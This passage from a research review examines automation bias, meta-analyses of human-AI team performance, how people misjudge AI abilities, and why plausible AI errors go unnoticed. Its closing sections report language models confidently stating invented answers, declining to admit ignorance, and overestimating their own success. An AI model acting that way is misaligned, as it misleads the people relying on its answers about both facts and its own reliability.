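Language models can have a similar effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an experiment with 44 physicians recruited in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the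 six recommendations.

Physicians with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those with the flawed set scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. These averages cover six cases, and both groups got good advice on three of them. If the groups did equally well on those three, the drop on the others was about 28 points. The 20 hours of training did not prevent the drop, just as the prompting overview did not protect the consultants.

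### Planted errors and real ones

Both of these trials compared wrong advice with right advice and had no group that worked without AI, which makes the harm look larger than it is for someone deciding whether to use the tool. Suppose a doctor gets 75% of cases right alone, 85% with good advice and 65% with bad advice. A trial of this design would show a fall of 20 points, but only 10 of those are a loss compared with working alone. The other 10 are the gain from good advice.

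The lack of a group without AI hardly matters for the mammograms. The wrong suggestions could have done no harm only if inexperienced radiologists were right less than 20% of the time on their own, which is hard to believe. It is less clear whether the flawed advice did harm in the Pakistan trial. The physicians without AI in Goh and colleagues' trial scored 74%, about the same as the group given flawed advice in Pakistan. The doctors and cases were different, so the match may mean nothing, but it shows why the missing group matters.

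*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that planted errors in the AI's advice and also measured accuracy without AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy significantly below that baseline, while correct advice raised the chance of an accurate decision tenfold (presumably this means the odds).

Even with a baseline, experiments with planted errors can't show how often a doctor would meet wrong advice at work, because the researchers set the error rate (30% in the main set of mammograms and 50% in the Pakistani trial). The researchers also choose which cases get the errors. A model's own mistakes tend, at least some of the time, to fall on cases that people also find difficult. A planted error can do more damage because it can fall on a case that any competent doctor would have got right.

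*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) shows how much a control group can matter when measuring over-reliance on AI. Physicians talked to simulated patients while an AI system suggested diagnoses, and a control group worked without it. When the system's suggestion was wrong, physicians using it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 56.9% of cases, compared with 40.4% in the control group, which never saw the suggestion. Attributing every match to the AI would therefore overstate its effect more than threefold. The difference of 16.5 points was not statistically significant. This is a usual problem in studies that rely on an AI's naturally occurring errors, because there are seldom enough of them.

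The consultants' brand case falls between the two designs, because GPT-4 made the error itself but the researchers chose the case to elicit it.

### Averages over hundreds of experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that combines the results of 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 into one estimate. This avoids depending on one research team's choice of task. The meta-analysis includes only experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

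They converted every result to Hedges' g, the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.64 means the average person in one group outscores about 74% of the other group.

They found that people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the person alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Both results can be true at once, as in the invented contract summary.

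In one experiment from their sample, people received advice on two kinds of task from an AI that was 73% accurate on both.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | Gap to person alone | Gap to the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +9 |

Vaccaro and colleagues also found that results differed by type of task. On decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options, human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). On creation tasks, where people produce something open-ended such as a text or an image, they did better than either alone (g = 0.19). The difference between the two types was statistically significant, but the gain on creation tasks was not, since only 34 of the 370 results came from such tasks.

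The −0.27 compares people using AI with the better of the person alone and the AI alone, so it doesn't show that AI makes people worse at decisions. People may still decide better with AI than without it, as they did with the hotel reviews.

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that AI help works better on creation tasks because they contain routine parts that a person can hand over, such as filling in the details of a picture once the person has decided what it should show. In most of the decision experiments, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and the person then had the final say. The brand case had both types of task, and AI made the consultants worse at choosing the brand but better at writing the note.

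The other large influence was whether the person or the AI was better at the task alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice on it. However, the consultants were better than GPT-4 at the brand case and still did worse when they used it. Margondai and colleagues point out that most of the experiments predate the leading language models and that many used simple classifiers, which only sort items into categories.

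*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) addressed that gap with a meta-analysis limited to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code. AI agents search for the experiments, read them and extract the numbers, and they repeat the process as new papers appear. The October 2026 release covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

| | Experiments to mid-2023, mostly not generative AI | Generative AI, October 2026 |
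|---|---|---|
| Person with AI against person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The pattern is the same, but the advantage for stronger people is less clear. In the generative AI experiments, people with AI did much better than people alone when the AI was better than the people, but not when the people were better, as the consultants were. On average, then, people who are already better than the model can expect little help from it.

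Combinations of people and AI also did better when the two handled different parts of the job, and when the AI explained its answers, though explanations had made no difference in the 2024 analysis. Vaccaro and colleagues treat all of these patterns as exploratory, because experiments that divide the work differently usually differ in other ways too.

The averages have weaknesses that could hide harm. Smaller experiments reported larger benefits over people alone, which can happen when small trials with disappointing results go unpublished, although a standard test for missing studies did not find any. The comparison with the better of the person or the AI working alone rests on only 54 of the 451 experiments, because few researchers measured the AI by itself. More than 90% of the variation between results reflects real differences between the experiments, not chance, so AI help could easily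 have lowered performance on some tasks despite the average gain of 0.53.

Using AI agents for the analysis adds a risk of error. Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of 30 papers at each stage themselves. They also had an agent built on a rival company's model check the work. The agent agreed with 90% of decisions about which abstracts to keep and 83% of decisions about which papers to include, and it found no wrong numbers in the 30 papers whose data it checked.

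Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* that language models improved the quality of clinicians' documentation, but that factual errors remained frequent, at roughly 26% to 36%. They call the combined evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

### Gains on tasks that ChatGPT could not do

*Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers* reports BCG's second large experiment on AI, in which Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave consultants data science problems that were outside their own skills and that ChatGPT could not solve by itself. The consultants with ChatGPT did much better than those without it, the opposite of what the brand case would lead us to expect.

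The experiment ran in March and April 2024. Of 986 consultants who enrolled, 573 started and 487 finished. More than 60% had never written code or knew only the basics. Half had GPT-4 and a short training session on using it for technical problems. The control group had a session on the resources programmers normally use, such as Google and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers.

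Each consultant did two of three tasks, with 90 minutes for each:

- writing Python code to clean and merge two sets of sales data and find the five customers with the highest average for a period
- finding the faults in a flawed statistical analysis and interpreting its charts
- building a model of how predictable international football matches are

BCG's data scientists and a research team at OpenAI designed the tasks so that ChatGPT would get them wrong on its own. Another 44 BCG data scientists did the tasks without AI to set a benchmark. The figures below come from an earlier version of the paper, *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*.

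| Task | Without ChatGPT, points below the data scientists | With ChatGPT, points below the data scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 63 | 14 |
| Statistics | 32 | 12 |
| Prediction | 43 | 26 |

Most consultants in the brand case were right on their own, so GPT-4's wrong answer could replace many correct ones. In the coding task, most consultants could do very little alone. According to BCG, those without ChatGPT often got little further than opening the files and cleaning up the first few fields. GPT-4's code was incomplete but much better than that, so the task was inside the frontier for them.

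The scoring also mattered. Graders divided the coding task into ten steps and gave credit for each, so someone who got most of the way scored well. Five people with ChatGPT, out of 167 who submitted the task, gave a fully correct answer by naming the right five customers, and nobody in the control group did. The brand case was marked only as right or wrong.

BCG reports that on the prediction task, participants with ChatGPT were more likely to be misled than those without it, because ChatGPT tended to get the goal wrong when someone pasted in the whole task at once. Participants with ChatGPT still scored higher on average.

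Using ChatGPT did not teach the consultants the skills. On five technical questions they answered afterwards without it, those who had used it did no better than the control group. They also judged its abilities less accurately. Wiles and colleagues asked everyone how likely GPT-4 was to solve seven problems, including four it could not solve, such as choosing the best next move in noughts and crosses. On those four, people who had just used it for hours rated its chances 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the control group did.

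BCG employed several of the paper's authors and paid Wiles as a consultant during the experiment, and another author works at OpenAI. Both companies have an interest in a finding that AI extends what staff can do. Half of the people who enrolled dropped out before finishing, although dropout rates were similar in the two groups and the main results hold up after correcting for dropout.

Medical trials with inexperienced participants had similar results. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026), 68 students diagnosed cases with or without a language model. Students with a model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those without. On a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model were right, and none of those without one were. In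 *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), doctors used a language model's lists of possible diagnoses for rare blood diseases. The lists helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, and the gains shrank markedly when the model's output was biased towards a wrong answer.

How well people do alone therefore explains much of the pattern, but not all of it. The weaker Kenyan entrepreneurs did worse with AI help, and so did members of the public who were naming medical conditions, although neither group had much expertise to begin with. Both had to pick the right suggestion from several without being able to tell which it was. The medical students also had to choose, but from better suggestions, and they had several years of training to draw on when describing and judging a case.

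The table covers the trials that had a comparison group without the AI.

| Who did what | Without the AI | What the AI offered | Result with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants choosing a brand | 84.5% right | A convincing wrong answer | Worse: 65.2% right |
| Members of the public naming medical conditions | Web search or own knowledge, with odds of success 1.76 times higher | Right and wrong suggestions mixed together | Worse: under 34.5% named a relevant one |
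| Members of the public choosing how to respond to symptoms | About 43% right | Advice that was right about half the time | No clear difference |
| Kenyan entrepreneurs with weaker businesses | Low performance | Open-ended business advice | About 8% worse |
| Kenyan entrepreneurs with stronger businesses | High performance | Similar advice | Just over 15% better |
| Health professionals given planted wrong advice | Baseline accuracy | A wrong diagnosis | Worse than the baseline |
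| Physicians in simulated consultations, when the AI was wrong | 40.4% made the same mistake | The system's own wrong diagnosis | 56.9% made it, not a significant difference |
| Physicians with written cases | 74% | GPT-4, which scored 16 points higher alone | 76%, not a significant difference |
| Medical students diagnosing rheumatic diseases | 32.4% right | Mostly good suggestions | Better: 77.5% right |
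| Consultants doing data science | 32 to 63 points below experts | Useful steps towards an answer, but not a correct one | Better by 17 to 49 points |

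## Why people misjudge which tasks AI can do

In most experiments so far, researchers decided which task people would do with AI, but in ordinary work people decide for themselves, usually after seeing a system handle a few other tasks. They tend to reason about the system as they would about a person.

When a person does a hard task well, they can usually do easier, related tasks too. Suppose a firm hires a bookkeeper who sorts out a year of badly kept accounts in her first week. Her manager can reasonably trust her with the petty cash without testing her, because anyone who can do the first job learned to add up receipts long before. He could infer much less from seeing a language model do the same work. In an economics question, Llama-2, a model that Meta released in 2023, correctly worked out how much of their income consumers were spending, then got a line of basic arithmetic wrong.

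People seem slow to give up the assumption that an AI that is good at one task will be good at others. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants still expected an AI agent's abilities to be highly correlated after seeing evidence that they were not, and they never fully learned its strengths and weaknesses.

### Generalising from one answer

The Llama-2 example comes from *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, in which Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) set out to measure this kind of inference. They call it the human generalization function, a rule that takes one question and a model's answer to it and returns a person's belief that the model will get another question right.

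Researchers asked people online how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly, then showed them how the model had answered a different question and asked for the estimate again. They did not say which model it was. The questions came from 79 test tasks, on subjects from law to keeping track of players who swap positions in a football match. The researchers gathered 18,972 before-and-after judgements.

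Most random pairs of questions left people's estimates unchanged, so the researchers focused on pairs more likely to change them. They also trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's minds. Given one pair that did and one that didn't, BERT could tell which was which 81% of the time, so people's inferences follow a pattern. GPT-4, prompted with ten examples, was right 64% of the time. BERT predicted that a wrong answer about chemistry would make people doubt the AI on metabolism, while a right answer about a television sitcom would not affect what they expected in arithmetic. Wrong answers changed beliefs more often than right ones (46% against 32%).

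Vafa and colleagues show how the inferences people make about an AI's abilities can make a better model worse to use. Suppose a user has 30 maths questions, ten each in arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus. One system can do only the arithmetic. Its user finds this out, delegates only the arithmetic and gets ten right answers. Another system can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Its user sees it solve a multivariable problem and concludes that it is good at maths, which would be a reasonable inference about a person. The user then delegates everything and gets 20 right answers and ten wrong ones. The second system is at least as good on every question, but if a mistake does more harm than a right answer does good, its user would have been better off with the first.

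### Why the stronger models scored worse

Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models by simulating people's decisions to delegate. They asked each model 500 random pairs of questions and used BERT's predictions to estimate how confident a person would be that the model would answer the second question correctly after seeing its answer to the first. They assumed that the person delegates a question whenever this confidence is above a threshold, which depends on how harmful a mistake would be. The threshold is 50% if a mistake does as much harm as a right answer does good, and 99% if it does 99 times as much.

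The score runs from 0 to 1. It is higher when the simulated person is confident about questions the model gets right and doubtful about questions it gets wrong. At higher thresholds, wrong answers count for more.

| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2, largest version | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
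| Llama-2, smallest version | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.390 | 0.388 |
| Alpaca, a small model | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 was the best of the eight models when mistakes mattered little and the worst when they mattered a great deal. Vafa and colleagues attribute this to false confidence. People see a strong model answer more questions correctly, so they expect more of it on other questions, including those it will get wrong. A weak model fails often, so people are less likely to rely on it.

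The mechanism is plausible, but there is little evidence that it makes strong models worse in practice. The scores in the last column differ by only 0.013 from best to worst. At that threshold, the score is almost entirely the average doubt about questions the model got wrong. The scores imply that the simulated person gave those wrong answers a little over a 60% chance of being right, for both GPT-4 and Alpaca. Because the score is an average, it also ignores how many wrong answers there were, and GPT-4 presumably gave far fewer. No one in the study delegated anything. The simulation supports only the narrower claim that people were no better at predicting GPT-4's mistakes than those of much weaker models, and perhaps slightly worse.

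### What is hard for people

The survey treated all kinds of inference together. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, concentrate on difficulty, which is probably the most natural thing to go by. Teachers rely on it all the time. Take two invented pupils:

| | Strong pupil | Weak pupil |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting an easy question right | 99% | 90% |
| Chance of getting a hard question right | 60% | 10% |

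A teacher who doesn't know whether she is facing the strong pupil or the weak one starts at 50–50. If the pupil gets the hard question right, the chance that it is the strong one rises to 86%, but a right answer to the easy question raises it only to 52%. Missing the hard question lowers the chance to 31%, and missing the easy one lowers it to 9%. The teacher therefore learns most from successes on hard questions and failures on easy ones. Dreyfuss and Raux call this reasoning the Ability Model, and the statistics behind standardised tests rest on the same idea.

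Using human difficulty to predict what an AI can do works only if questions that are hard for people are also hard for the AI. Dreyfuss and Raux call the tendency to make this prediction human projection. They describe the difficulty people imagine for an AI as a weighted average, λ × (difficulty for humans) + (1 − λ) × (difficulty for the AI). At λ = 1, a person assumes the two difficulties are the same, and the closer λ is to 0, the more the person's estimate reflects the actual difficulty for the AI.

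One study tested adults and ChatGPT on 414 multiple-choice maths problems from an international school assessment, ranging from fourth grade to the end of high school. Adults recruited online got 67% right on average, while ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5 in August 2023, got 82%. The adults did much worse on some problems than on others, but ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty. How hard a problem was for people explained 0.2% of the variation in whether ChatGPT solved it.

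The researchers then paid 911 people to predict whether ChatGPT had solved particular problems, and another 222 to predict whether a randomly chosen person had. People expected ChatGPT to get about 90% of the easiest problems right and about 65% of the hardest. They overrated it on problems most adults can solve without help and underrated it on problems where help would have been most useful. The first error leads to over-reliance and the second to under-reliance.

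Participants also saw one of ChatGPT's answers to a different problem and could revise their estimate. They reacted much as the teacher would. A success on a hard problem raised expectations by an estimated 13 percentage points more than a success on an easy one. A failure on an easy problem lowered them by an estimated 5 points more than a failure on a hard one, though neither difference was justified for ChatGPT.

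Participants seem to have pictured ChatGPT as a person who is good at maths. As problems got harder, expectations of ChatGPT fell only half as steeply as expectations of a person. But when Dreyfuss and Raux looked only at the people with the highest opinion of the human test-taker, the two slopes were almost the same.

### Delegating everything or nothing

Someone who judges both people and AI by a single level of ability will find it hard to split work between them. They assume that an AI that beats people at hard tasks must also beat them at easy ones. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that a person who fully projects human task difficulty onto AI never settles on using it for only one of two types of task, even when that is the best choice.

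In one experiment, 117 people chose whether a human or an AI should solve each of 60 maths problems, and after each choice they saw whether their pick had succeeded. Half the problems were at grade-school level and half at high-school level, with a coloured border showing which was which. Humans solved 78% of the grade-school problems and 23% of the high-school ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. Participants then decided who should do ten more problems of each type. The best choice was to give the AI only the high-school problems.

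Half the participants used "Morgan", an AI with a name, a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The other half used a "black box" that the researchers described without any reference to a person. Of those using Morgan, 34% gave the AI all the work, compared with 15% of those using the black box. The share who made the best choice was 55% with Morgan and 73% with the black box. So presenting the AI much as commercial chatbots are presented made people worse at dividing the work.

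That sample was small. In an earlier one of 309 people, the black box also reduced the share who gave the AI everything, but it did not increase the share who made the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux think many people in that sample had misjudged which problems were hard for humans, so they told the second sample the school level of each problem type. Giving the AI everything was also a fairly small mistake. On average, it would produce 13.2 right answers out of 20, compared with 14.4 for the best choice and 10.1 for giving everything to people.

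### Mistakes that no person would make

Projection can also discourage people from using a useful system. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website. Dewey matches each question to a library of answers that people have checked, so it never makes up advice, but it sometimes answers the wrong question. Asked for the best brand of car seat, it might explain where in the car to install one, or it might discuss brands of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person could conceivably give the first one after mishearing the question.

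The researchers showed 905 current and expecting parents three useful conversations with Dewey and then two useless ones. For half of the parents, the useless answers were misunderstandings that other parents had rated as fairly reasonable for a human. The other half saw equally useless but stranger answers, and their estimate of Dewey's accuracy fell by 80% more. When offered a link to either Dewey or a collection of parenting articles, 49% of the first group and 39% of the second chose Dewey. In the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used it. That is only about 15 people and 6 people, so the difference in use is uncertain.

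A new user knows very little about how an AI was trained, so "how would a person do?" is a sensible place to start, and Dreyfuss and Raux don't call this projection a bias. How well it works varies by field, depending on how closely AI difficulty follows human difficulty. In *SciPredict* (2026), a test of how well language models predict the results of experiments in the natural sciences, models were more accurate on questions that human experts rated as easier and more feasible. The experts' ratings predicted the models' accuracy better than the models' own confidence did. In such a field, an expert who assumes that AI will also struggle with the questions people find hard will often be right.

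### Bidding for an unreliable tool

If failures on easy tasks damage people's confidence more than failures on hard ones, they should also make people use a tool less. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, with 577 US adults and a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions.

Participants first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams, ranging from three boxes in a row to seven boxes with a fork or a loop. They earned 10 cents each time they correctly predicted whether it would succeed. Depending on the group, the researchers made the tool fail on one, three or five of the ten diagrams, either the simplest or the most complex ones. They showed the diagrams in roughly rising or falling order of difficulty so that the pattern was easy to notice.

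Participants then saw sketches of new diagrams and bid for the chance to have the tool draw each one from their own instructions. A successful drawing earned them 50 cents. For each sketch, the computer picked a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. Because the bid determined whether participants bought the chance but not how much they paid, their best strategy was to bid exactly what they thought it was worth. The researchers could therefore treat the bid as a measure of reliance. Participants did not see any of their own results until the end, so they could not learn from them during the task.

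People bid less when the tool made more errors. The middle column below gives the calculated value of a bid if the tool kept succeeding at the rate people had just seen.

| Failures in ten demonstrations | Break-even bid at that success rate | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.45 | $0.27 |
| 3 | $0.35 | $0.24 |
| 5 | $0.25 | $0.21 |

Each step down in the average bid was statistically significant, but bids fell by only 6 cents while the break-even value fell by 20. Participants had to write the instructions themselves, and some probably disliked gambling, which would explain why bids were low throughout. It is harder to explain why bids changed so little between a tool that nearly always worked and one that failed half the time. Some people may have given more weight to their existing opinion of AI than to ten demonstrations.

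People who had seen the tool fail on simple diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who had seen it fail on complex ones bid 25 cents, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.16). Anthis and colleagues had predicted a clear gap and registered the prediction in advance. They had also expected the gap to widen with more errors, but it didn't.

Two results suggest that difficulty mattered somewhat. Participants rated how useful they found AI in general before and after the experiment, and these ratings changed less favourably for those who had seen failures on simple diagrams (p = 0.036). Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who had seen five failures on simple diagrams bid significantly less than those who had seen five on complex ones. The second result came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs a new test.

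### A frontier that people can see

To explain the result, Anthis and colleagues separate alignment from clarity. Alignment is how well a tool's strengths and weaknesses match what the user expected beforehand. Clarity is how certain the user is about what those strengths and weaknesses are. A pocket calculator has both, although it is nothing like a person. A tool can also be misaligned but clear, if its failures follow a pattern that people soon notice. Anthis and colleagues suspect that their diagram tool was like this. Users can learn that a tool fails on simple tasks as easily as they can learn that it fails on complicated ones, and they can work with it once they know.

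This would also explain the parents' reactions to Dewey. They saw two baffling mistakes with no visible pattern, so they couldn't predict when the next one would come. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, though. Anthis and colleagues propose an experiment in which the errors either depend on something inconspicuous, such as an unusual character in a label, or occur at random. They expect people to rely less on a tool whose failures they can't predict than on one whose failures are strange but predictable.

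The two studies may not disagree much. In the maths experiment, an easy failure lowered expectations by about 5 percentage points more than a hard one. With a 50-cent reward, that difference is worth 2.5 cents, and the diagram experiment found a gap in bids of one to two cents. Anthis and colleagues planned their sample to detect a gap of about five cents, so they can rule out a large effect of difficulty on bids, but not one as small as Dreyfuss and Raux's figures would predict. The safest reading of both studies is that people learn more from easy failures than they should, and that this modestly affects how much they use a tool.

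How much people use a tool also doesn't show whether they use it for the right tasks. The diagram experiment's comparison averages each person's bids over simple and complex sketches. Someone who saw the tool fail on simple sketches, then bid high on complex ones and zero on simple ones, would have learned the frontier perfectly, but the average bid would not show it.

### Why experience teaches slowly

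The evidence so far suggests that practice may not correct these misjudgements. In BCG's data science experiment, hours of using ChatGPT made consultants worse at judging what it could do.

In the maths experiment, participants learned within seconds whether each answer was right, and a coloured border marked the type of problem. Even so, after 60 rounds with Morgan, almost half of them failed to make the best choice. Few jobs give such quick and clear feedback, and users remember wrong answers that nobody notices as successes. A consultant who recommends the wrong brand may not find out for years, if ever, and by then many other things will have affected the company's sales.

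People also see AI's results only on the tasks they delegate. Dreyfuss and Raux point out that a decision not to use AI can last indefinitely, because someone who never tries it never sees evidence that would change their mind. In their model, people who judge how hard a task is for AI by how hard it is for humans start using an improving AI too late and then use it for too much. Heavy users who delegate every task of a certain kind have the opposite problem, because they no longer see their own unaided results.

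Even with perfect feedback, people need many attempts to learn how reliable an AI is. An AI that fails on one task in ten has about a 35% chance of completing ten in a row without a mistake. People need to see about 30 successes in a row to be fairly sure that the failure rate is below 10%, and this applies only to that type of task.

Deciding what counts as one type of task is hard. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025), models that did well on some prediction tasks often did badly on others built from the same dataset. Broad subject expertise did not explain the differences. A manager who tests how well a model predicts five columns of a customer database can't assume it will do as well on a sixth.

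Wording also makes it harder to judge what AI can do. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (2025), Raux explains that two questions can mean the same thing to people and still lead a chatbot to different answers, as happened to the two people in the British medical trial who described the same bleed in the brain. A user who gets a bad answer can't easily tell whether the task is beyond the model and they should stop delegating it, or the question was badly worded and they should ask again. Morris and colleagues suggest measuring the unevenness that users perceive separately from the unevenness on benchmarks, partly because people differ so much in how well they write prompts.

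People who ask an AI whether it can do a task will tend to get an answer that is too optimistic. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked language models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 Python programming tasks, then had them try. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most could tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones better than chance, so their answers are still somewhat useful. The models in *SciPredict* were also often highly confident in wrong predictions.

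Finally, what people do learn goes out of date. Morris and colleagues compare two successive versions of Google's Gemini on a contest-level maths test and a set of visual puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro was far above the human average in maths but solved only 41% of the puzzles, against 64% for people. Gemini 3 Pro was slightly better at maths and solved 75% of the puzzles. Someone who had learned not to give visual puzzles to the old model would have been wrong to keep them from the new one. Mineault and colleagues likewise warn that developers may have fixed the fault in their chess example by the time anyone reads about it.

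## Why wrong AI answers look right

People tend to stop delegating a kind of task to an AI system when the results are repeatedly and visibly wrong. They keep delegating tasks whose results look fine, and some of those results are wrong. The errors left in delegated work are therefore mostly plausible ones, which a competent reader would not notice without redoing part of the work.

### Which errors get through

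Suppose an office worker gives an AI 100 spreadsheet formulas to write and 100 long reports to summarise, and it gets 20 of each wrong. A bad formula usually produces an error message or an absurd total, so the worker notices 18 of the 20. A summary that omits an important caveat reads like any other summary, so the worker notices only 4 of the 20 bad ones.

| Per 100 tasks | Formulas | Summaries |
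|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong outputs the worker notices | 18 | 4 |
| Wrong outputs the worker accepts | 2 | 16 |

The AI is equally reliable at both tasks, but the worker accepts eight times as many wrong summaries as wrong formulas. The ratio would be the same at any error rate, because it depends only on the share of errors the worker misses (80% for summaries and 10% for formulas).

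To the worker, the AI seems to fail at 18% of formulas and 4% of summaries, so taking back the formulas seems sensible. Before the change, the worker notices 11 errors per 100 delegated tasks and misses 9. Afterwards, with only summaries delegated, the worker notices 4 and misses 16, so the AI appears to have improved although the delegated work has got worse.

The worker has also taken back the wrong task. Suppose they would make 10 errors per 100 on either task without AI, and that they redo every wrong output they catch. Delegating the formulas leaves about 4 errors per 100, the 2 they miss and about 2 they make while redoing the other 18. Delegating the summaries leaves about 16. Ignoring checking time, formulas are inside the frontier for this worker and summaries are outside it, although the AI makes the same number of mistakes on each.

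Experiments support the individual steps of this argument better than the argument as a whole. People notice some errors much more readily than others. *But it sounded confident*, a study of medical advice from a chatbot, found that participants mostly agreed with the accurate replies. They were strongly sceptical of the inaccurate replies in some scenarios but showed notable agreement with them in others.

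Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested what happens when nobody points out the errors. Students answered 30 hard two-option questions on science, logic and probability, on which an earlier group had averaged 47%. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues treat the two models as equally persuasive. Five conversations are few, but without feedback, four wrong answers in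 a row did not make participants harder to persuade.

It is less certain that people take tasks back from AI after a visible error. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a survey of people's experiences with made-up answers, 31% reported a significant loss of trust, 20% a minor loss and 49% none. Participants also said they had changed how they used the systems, but these are self-reports.

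AI checkers also find wrong answers harder to catch when they look right. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) measured how well a language model could tell right answers from wrong ones, on a scale called d′ where 0 means it can't tell them apart. The model scored 5.08 when the wrong answer belonged to a different question, 3.07 when it was on topic but clearly wrong, 2.57 when it was plausible, and 1.78 when it was the model's own.

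### Correct grammar and invented facts

Errors look plausible partly because of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) work out which mistakes pretraining would produce even if all the training text were true. They use "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence.

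Their proof links writing to judging. A pretrained model gives every possible text a probability, so it can act as a judge that accepts any text whose probability is above a cutoff. They test this judge on a mixture of half valid texts and half random errors, and prove that, roughly,

rate of errors in what the model writes ≥ 2 × rate of errors in its judgements.

The factor of 2 appears because false texts make up only half of the judging test but could make up everything the model writes. Two small corrections also apply, but they are negligible when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities match how often things occur in its training text.

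Spelling, grammar and politeness follow patterns that recur constantly, so a model can easily tell good examples from bad ones and rarely gets them wrong. Birthdays follow no such pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model fresh from pretraining to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. It will still state them in a grammatical sentence, with a real month and a possible day, because pretraining is best at teaching the features that a reader can check at a glance.

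In November 2025, three chatbots were asked what PGGB stands for. It can stand for the Production Guild of Great Britain, but all three got it wrong, and none said it didn't know. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", both of which fit the initials. Claude named an investment fund whose initials did not fit.

### Why models guess

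Developers considerably reduce hallucinations in later stages of training, but they also compare models on tests that reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right therefore averages 0.3 points by guessing and zero by admitting ignorance. An earlier version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

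They also measured how this scoring affects one attempted fix. Four leading models from late 2025 each answered 4,326 factual questions. The researchers then had each model answer every question twice and decline whenever its two answers disagreed.

| Model | Right, one answer | Right, after the fix | Wrong, one answer | Wrong, after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
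| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The fix removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers, but every model would have dropped in a ranking by accuracy. Someone acting on the answers would usually prefer the fixed version.

This proves that the tests reward guessing, but not that the tests are the reason models guess. Developers can choose to accept a lower score. On the same questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than its GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini declined far more often and made many fewer errors, and OpenAI released it despite its lower accuracy. Most of the researchers worked at OpenAI, and their explanation puts much of the responsibility on tests used across the industry.

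### Training on human approval

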